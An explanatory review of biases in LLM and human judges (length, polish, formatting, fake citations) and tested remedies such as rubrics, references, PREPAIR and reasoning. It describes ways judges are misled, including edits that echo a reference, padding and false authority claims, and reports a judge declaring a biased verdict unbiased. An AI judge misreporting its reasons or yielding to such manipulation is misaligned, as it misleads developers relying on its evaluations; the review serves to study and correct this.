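Suppose quality and the cue each contribute a variance of 1 to each judge's score, and noise contributes 2. With nine judges, the average score has a reliability of 2 / 2.22, or 0.90, but its correlation with real quality is only 0.67. If the judges stop responding to the cue, reliability falls to 0.82 and the correlation with quality rises to 0.90. Someone who chose a grading format by its reliability would therefore pick the one that measures quality less accurately. Adding more judges reduces the noise but not the effect of the cue.

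In the legal data, two lawyers who compared answers of the same two levels for the same task agreed 55.3% of the time. They would agree 55.7% of the time if each independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer in every pair. A general lean towards the better, longer answers could therefore explain all of the agreement. However, the lawyers generally saw different versions of the answers, which would have hidden any agreement about particular versions.

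Studies often find that raters agree more in the pairwise format. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), for example, reports that people agreed more when they compared captions for images than when they rated them. Without a test that varies the cue, a larger *a*, a larger *b* or less noise could explain such results equally well.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people judged the same answers as text or as audio. With about nine raters for each answer, reliability was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, so the two were similarly consistent. But length influenced listeners less than readers, a difference the reliability figures alone don't show. Listeners also described their preferences more in terms of how well an answer suited the user than how much depth it had.

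## Tests of remedies that make quality easier to judge

A judge may favor longer or more polished answers because it can't tell which answer is better, or because it has learned to prefer length and polish. Making quality easier to judge should reduce this bias only in the first case. A remedy such as a reference answer can therefore test which explanation is right as well as improve grading, but only if the study measures how much the judge still favors length and polish as well as how accurate it is.

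In the scoring model, a remedy can make a judge more accurate without reducing the weight it gives to polish. Suppose a judge gives quality a weight of a = 1 and polish a weight of b = 0.6. It then prefers a plain answer that leads by 1 on quality to one that leads by 2 on polish 45% of the time. If a reference answer doubles a and leaves b alone, that figure rises to 69%, and b/a halves. But when two answers are equally good and one leads by 2 on polish, the judge still picks the polished one 77% of the time, as it did without the reference. A judge that had used polish only as a stand-in for quality should rely on it less once it has better evidence of quality. The cleanest test therefore uses pairs of equally good answers, which most studies of remedies don't include.

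### References, criteria and examples

Information about quality changed people's judgments a great deal in the experiments with CD players and with employers who knew how a candidate had performed.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave LLM judges comparable help with documents averaging about 9,250 tokens. Seven models took part, one of them both with and without reasoning, which makes eight judges. Each judge worked with no help, with a rubric, with reference material, or with both. These are the average percentages of verdicts that matched the experts':

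| What the judge assessed | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a final answer is correct | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| Research reports in plain text | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Research reports with their original layout | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
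| Insight in medical reviews | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

The reference helped most where it settled the question, because the judge then only had to check whether an answer matched it, which is much easier than checking a long argument. It made no useful difference when the judge had to decide which medical review was more insightful, since a reference can't settle that. Some of the losses may be technical, because references and rubrics lengthen the prompt, and the researchers counted a verdict as wrong if the prompt became too long to fit or the judge refused to answer.

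The benchmark doesn't vary any cue, but one of its cases shows the kind of problem a remedy would have to overcome. A chemist asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about field simulation in general, with a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to help AI judges and how much computation each required. The results for Qwen 3 4B, a small model, cover four categories of answer pairs from RewardBench. The hard chat pairs, mostly from LLMBar, are the ones where polish is likely to mislead a judge.

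| Help | Accuracy on hard chat pairs | Average accuracy | Computing, relative to no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 79.1% | 1 |
| Rubric | 68.9% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer written by a stronger model | 70.3% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Seven example pairs with correct verdicts | 69.4% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 78.8% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

References, rubrics and examples each raised accuracy on the hard chat pairs by about 10 points, as we would expect if part of the problem is that quality is hard to see. The examples require far more processing because the judge has to read all seven pairs for every judgment. The judge also has to be able to use the help. The smallest model in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse on average with a reference than without one.

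In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration examples reduce bias. They added misleading cues, such as a claim that most people favoured the wrong answer, and showed judges examples of unbiased verdicts. The examples improved results on questions of preference by 27% at best, and typically by less, but had inconsistent effects on questions of fact.

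Criteria seem to work best when they define quality. A rubric raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on safety questions from 84.2% to 95.3%, more than reasoning did, because it specified what a proper refusal looks like and when a refusal is unnecessary. General headings help much less. *Judging the Judges* tested a rubric with five headings (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) on LLMBar, which tests whether an answer follows the instruction exactly. The rubric changed four judges' performance by 2 points or less and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 8 points. None of the five headings directly covers following the instruction exactly.

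Criteria have also had mixed results with human judges. Crowd workers who first checked for particular errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely, but lawyers who used rubrics did worse than lawyers who simply compared answers.

### Help that brings its own cues

A reference answer gives the judge something new to be swayed by, namely how closely an answer resembles it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, had an LLM edit the worse answer in each pair so that it echoed the reference or played to the rubric. The edits were supposed to leave the meaning intact. Averaged over six judges, the change in accuracy from adding each kind of help was:

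| Help | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with the worse answer edited |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | +3.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Rubric | +1.0 points | −1.0 points |

The losses are small. The edits also lowered the accuracy of judges that never saw the reference, by 6 points for Qwen2.5 32B, so some edits may have improved the answer.

In a more targeted test, judges had to find the mistake in a mathematical solution. The researchers rewrote solutions in the style of the reference, with phrases such as "let x be" and "therefore". GPT-4o mini then missed 55% of the mistakes it had previously found, compared with 8% in unchanged solutions. The reference was a correct official solution, so the fault lay in how the judge used it.

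Rubrics fail in a different way, by drawing judges' attention away from whatever they leave out. When Li and colleagues edited creative writing to exploit gaps in a rubric, scores rose enough to meet the researchers' threshold in 15% to 29% of cases, compared with 4% to 19% for unedited writing. Long rubrics also overload judges. Judges applying many criteria at once to role-play dialogues with up to 20 faults never found more than about 15. Asking about one criterion at a time removed this limit, but judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none, and each criterion needed a separate call to the model.

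Other researchers have found further problems with rubrics:

- *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies interference between criteria that a judge assesses together.
- *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats choosing a score from a rubric as a multiple-choice question, and found that six judges favoured options at particular places in the list.
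- The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks if they include irrelevant criteria.

People can also rely too heavily on help. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before forming their own usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. A machine's verdict is a poorer guide than a correct reference, but both give the judge an answer before any checking starts. Asking people for their own verdict first avoids this but takes more work.

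### Assessing each answer before comparing

PREPAIR, the method proposed in *The Comparative Trap*, changes when the judge sees the second answer. It has three steps:

1. The judge reads the request and the first answer, and writes an assessment.
2. It does the same for the second answer, without seeing the first.
3. It reads both answers and both assessments, and picks the better answer.

In one LLMBar pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists uses of AI in medicine, finance and elsewhere. When asked to explain its comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list for its breadth. When it first assessed the list alone, it mentioned that the user had wanted a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

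The gain might come from writing separate assessments and have nothing to do with hiding the other answer. To check, the researchers ran a control in which the judge saw both answers from the start but wrote about each one separately. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on the 319 misleading pairs:

| Judge | Ordinary pairwise | Control | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
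| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

The control barely improved on ordinary pairwise grading, so for the weaker judges the benefit came from hiding the other answer. Llama 3.1 8B reached 70.8% with PREPAIR, which is higher than both of its conflicting pairwise figures. GPT-4o did no better with PREPAIR than with the control. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, PREPAIR changed the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o by less than a point and lowered those of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points each.

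PREPAIR gives the judge no new information about what a good answer looks like, so its success suggests that seeing answers side by side can distract a judge more strongly than it suggests that the judge lacked a standard. But having a standard also helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. When it wrote its own criteria for each request before an ordinary comparison, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, about as much as with PREPAIR. Using both methods raised it to 58.3%.

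PREPAIR calls the model three times to compare one pair of answers, instead of once. It adds fewer calls per pair when a developer ranks many answers to the same request, because the separate assessment of each answer can be reused. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 calls, and PREPAIR adds ten more.

### Time to check and reasoning before the verdict

An LLM's closest equivalent to extra time is reasoning at length before giving a verdict. To test whether this reduces the bias toward longer answers, Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse answer in each pair and counted how often Qwen 3 4B changed its verdict. On hard chat pairs, it changed 40.6% of its verdicts without reasoning and 28.1% with reasoning.

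Some of that improvement comes from steadier judgment overall. The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, and the judge changed 15.9% of its verdicts without reasoning and 10.9% with it. Subtracting these figures leaves a length effect of about 25 percentage points without reasoning and 17 with it. The subtraction is rough because the length test used only questions with checkable answers, but reasoning does seem to have reduced the effect of length on this judge.

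*Judging the Judges* comes closer to the test with equally good answers. It used 50 pairs in which one version was usually much longer but added no new facts. Its length score runs from −1, if the judge always prefers the shorter version, to 1, if it always prefers the longer one.

| Judge | LLMBar accuracy, without and with reasoning | Preference for length, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
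| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5%, 83.5% | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0%, 87.0% | −0.12, 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4%, 76.4% | −0.04, 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5%, 70.5% | 0.44, 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0%, 83.0% | 0.24, 0.32 |

Reasoning made four of the five judges more accurate on LLMBar, yet none of them favored longer answers any less. This matches the opening example, where a rises and b stays the same, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges use length only when they can't assess quality. But with 50 pairs, changes of 0.1 or 0.2 could be due to chance, and a fuller explanation can be better even if it contains no new facts.

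The same reasoning step had a different effect on formatting bias. It reduced the preference for Markdown over plain prose from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges may value length for its own sake, while formatting may sway them mainly before they examine an answer closely.

Models trained to reason are not reliably harder to mislead. Wang and colleagues attached false claims of authority to wrong answers on factual multiple-choice questions. Averaged over four subjects, DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 points of accuracy and its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 lost 22. In the other matched pair, the reasoning model lost 20 points and the non-reasoning Llama 3.3 70B lost 14. Inserting a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between two options also made reasoning models in particular more likely to choose the later one. Turning reasoning on lowered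 Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5% on the long documents in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

The evidence on giving people more time is weaker. Lawyers chose the better answer more often on tasks that took them longer, but they set their own pace, so the tasks may have differed in other ways. The readers given a 5,000-token passage all had the same three-minute limit, so their results don't show what more time would do.

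### Warnings about a cue

A warning about a cue gives the judge no information about the answers themselves. If the warning works, either the judge already knew enough to assess the answers, or the judge has started giving lower scores to every answer that has the cue.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried two versions of this remedy. In the first, the instructions named the bias before the judge saw the answers. In the second, the judge gave a verdict, criticised it for signs of the named bias and then decided again. These are the percentages of correct verdicts with ordinary instructions, with a warning and with self-criticism, in that order:

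| Judge | Fake citations | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8, 90.6, 84.4 | 94.0, 95.2, 98.6 | 97.6, 96.8, 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2, 82.8, 82.4 | 95.0, 94.4, 95.8 | 95.2, 94.6, 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0, 74.8, 65.6 | 76.4, 75.4, 91.6 | 91.2, 90.8, 95.6 |

Warnings greatly reduced judges' errors with fake citations but barely reduced those with length or formatting. Claude made few length or formatting errors to begin with, but Gemma got nearly a quarter of the length pairs wrong and the warning didn't help. A judge can follow "distrust citations" without knowing anything else, but to follow "don't favour length" it has to work out how much of a longer answer is padding.

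The warning may help less than the citation result suggests. The researchers put fabricated citations only in the wrong answers, so a judge that marked down every citation would have scored perfectly. A fair test would also include pairs where the correct answer has a genuine citation.

Self-criticism had the opposite strengths. It raised Gemma's accuracy on the length pairs by 15 points, but it corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes with fake citations, while the warning corrected 62. Claude often recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, then declared its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. This fits Marioriyad and colleagues' finding that the reasons judges give are a poor guide to what influenced their verdicts. More specific instructions also helped. Claude's accuracy on length pairs rose by only 0.8 points when it was asked to look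 for "any systematic bias", compared with 4.6 when it was told what to look for.

A warning adds one or two sentences to the prompt, while self-criticism requires running the model additional times. Both require someone to have thought of the bias beforehand, unless a general prompt is enough.

People also respond to some warnings, such as the one about handwriting, but not to others, such as the one about print size. The parallel with LLM judges is loose because none of these experiments gave both groups the same warning about the same answers. Length would be the most useful cue to test this way, since LLM judges barely respond to warnings about it and people's response is uncertain.

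### Corrections that don't make quality easier to see

One common remedy that doesn't change the judge itself is to ask it twice, swapping the order of the answers, and keep the verdict only if it is the same both times. This filters out verdicts that depend on which answer came first, because they change when the order does. It doesn't filter out a preference for length or formatting, because those stay with the answer. A judge that always picks the longer answer will pick it both times, so its verdict will be kept.

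In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order of the answers changed the preference for Markdown by no more than 0.06. It doubled the cost and lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 points. The method counted a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, and LLMBar has no ties, so it discarded some correct verdicts.

The second remedy is a statistical correction, such as LMSYS's style control or the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the scoring model, the correction calculates b × cue and subtracts it from the total. The judge at the start of this section gave the plain answer a total of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Adding back the 1.2 due to polish raises the total to 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning.

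Subtracting the effect of length from a judge's scores works equally well whether the judge likes polish for its own sake or relies on it because quality is hard to see. A ranking that improves after this correction is therefore not evidence for or against evaluability. The correction is easy to apply, but it can't fix individual wrong verdicts, and it can remove some credit for real quality along with the effect of length.

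Developers can also use a small set of answers with trustworthy labels to estimate and correct an LLM judge's errors on the remaining answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A laboratory that would need 1,000 expert labels to measure its newest model without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.
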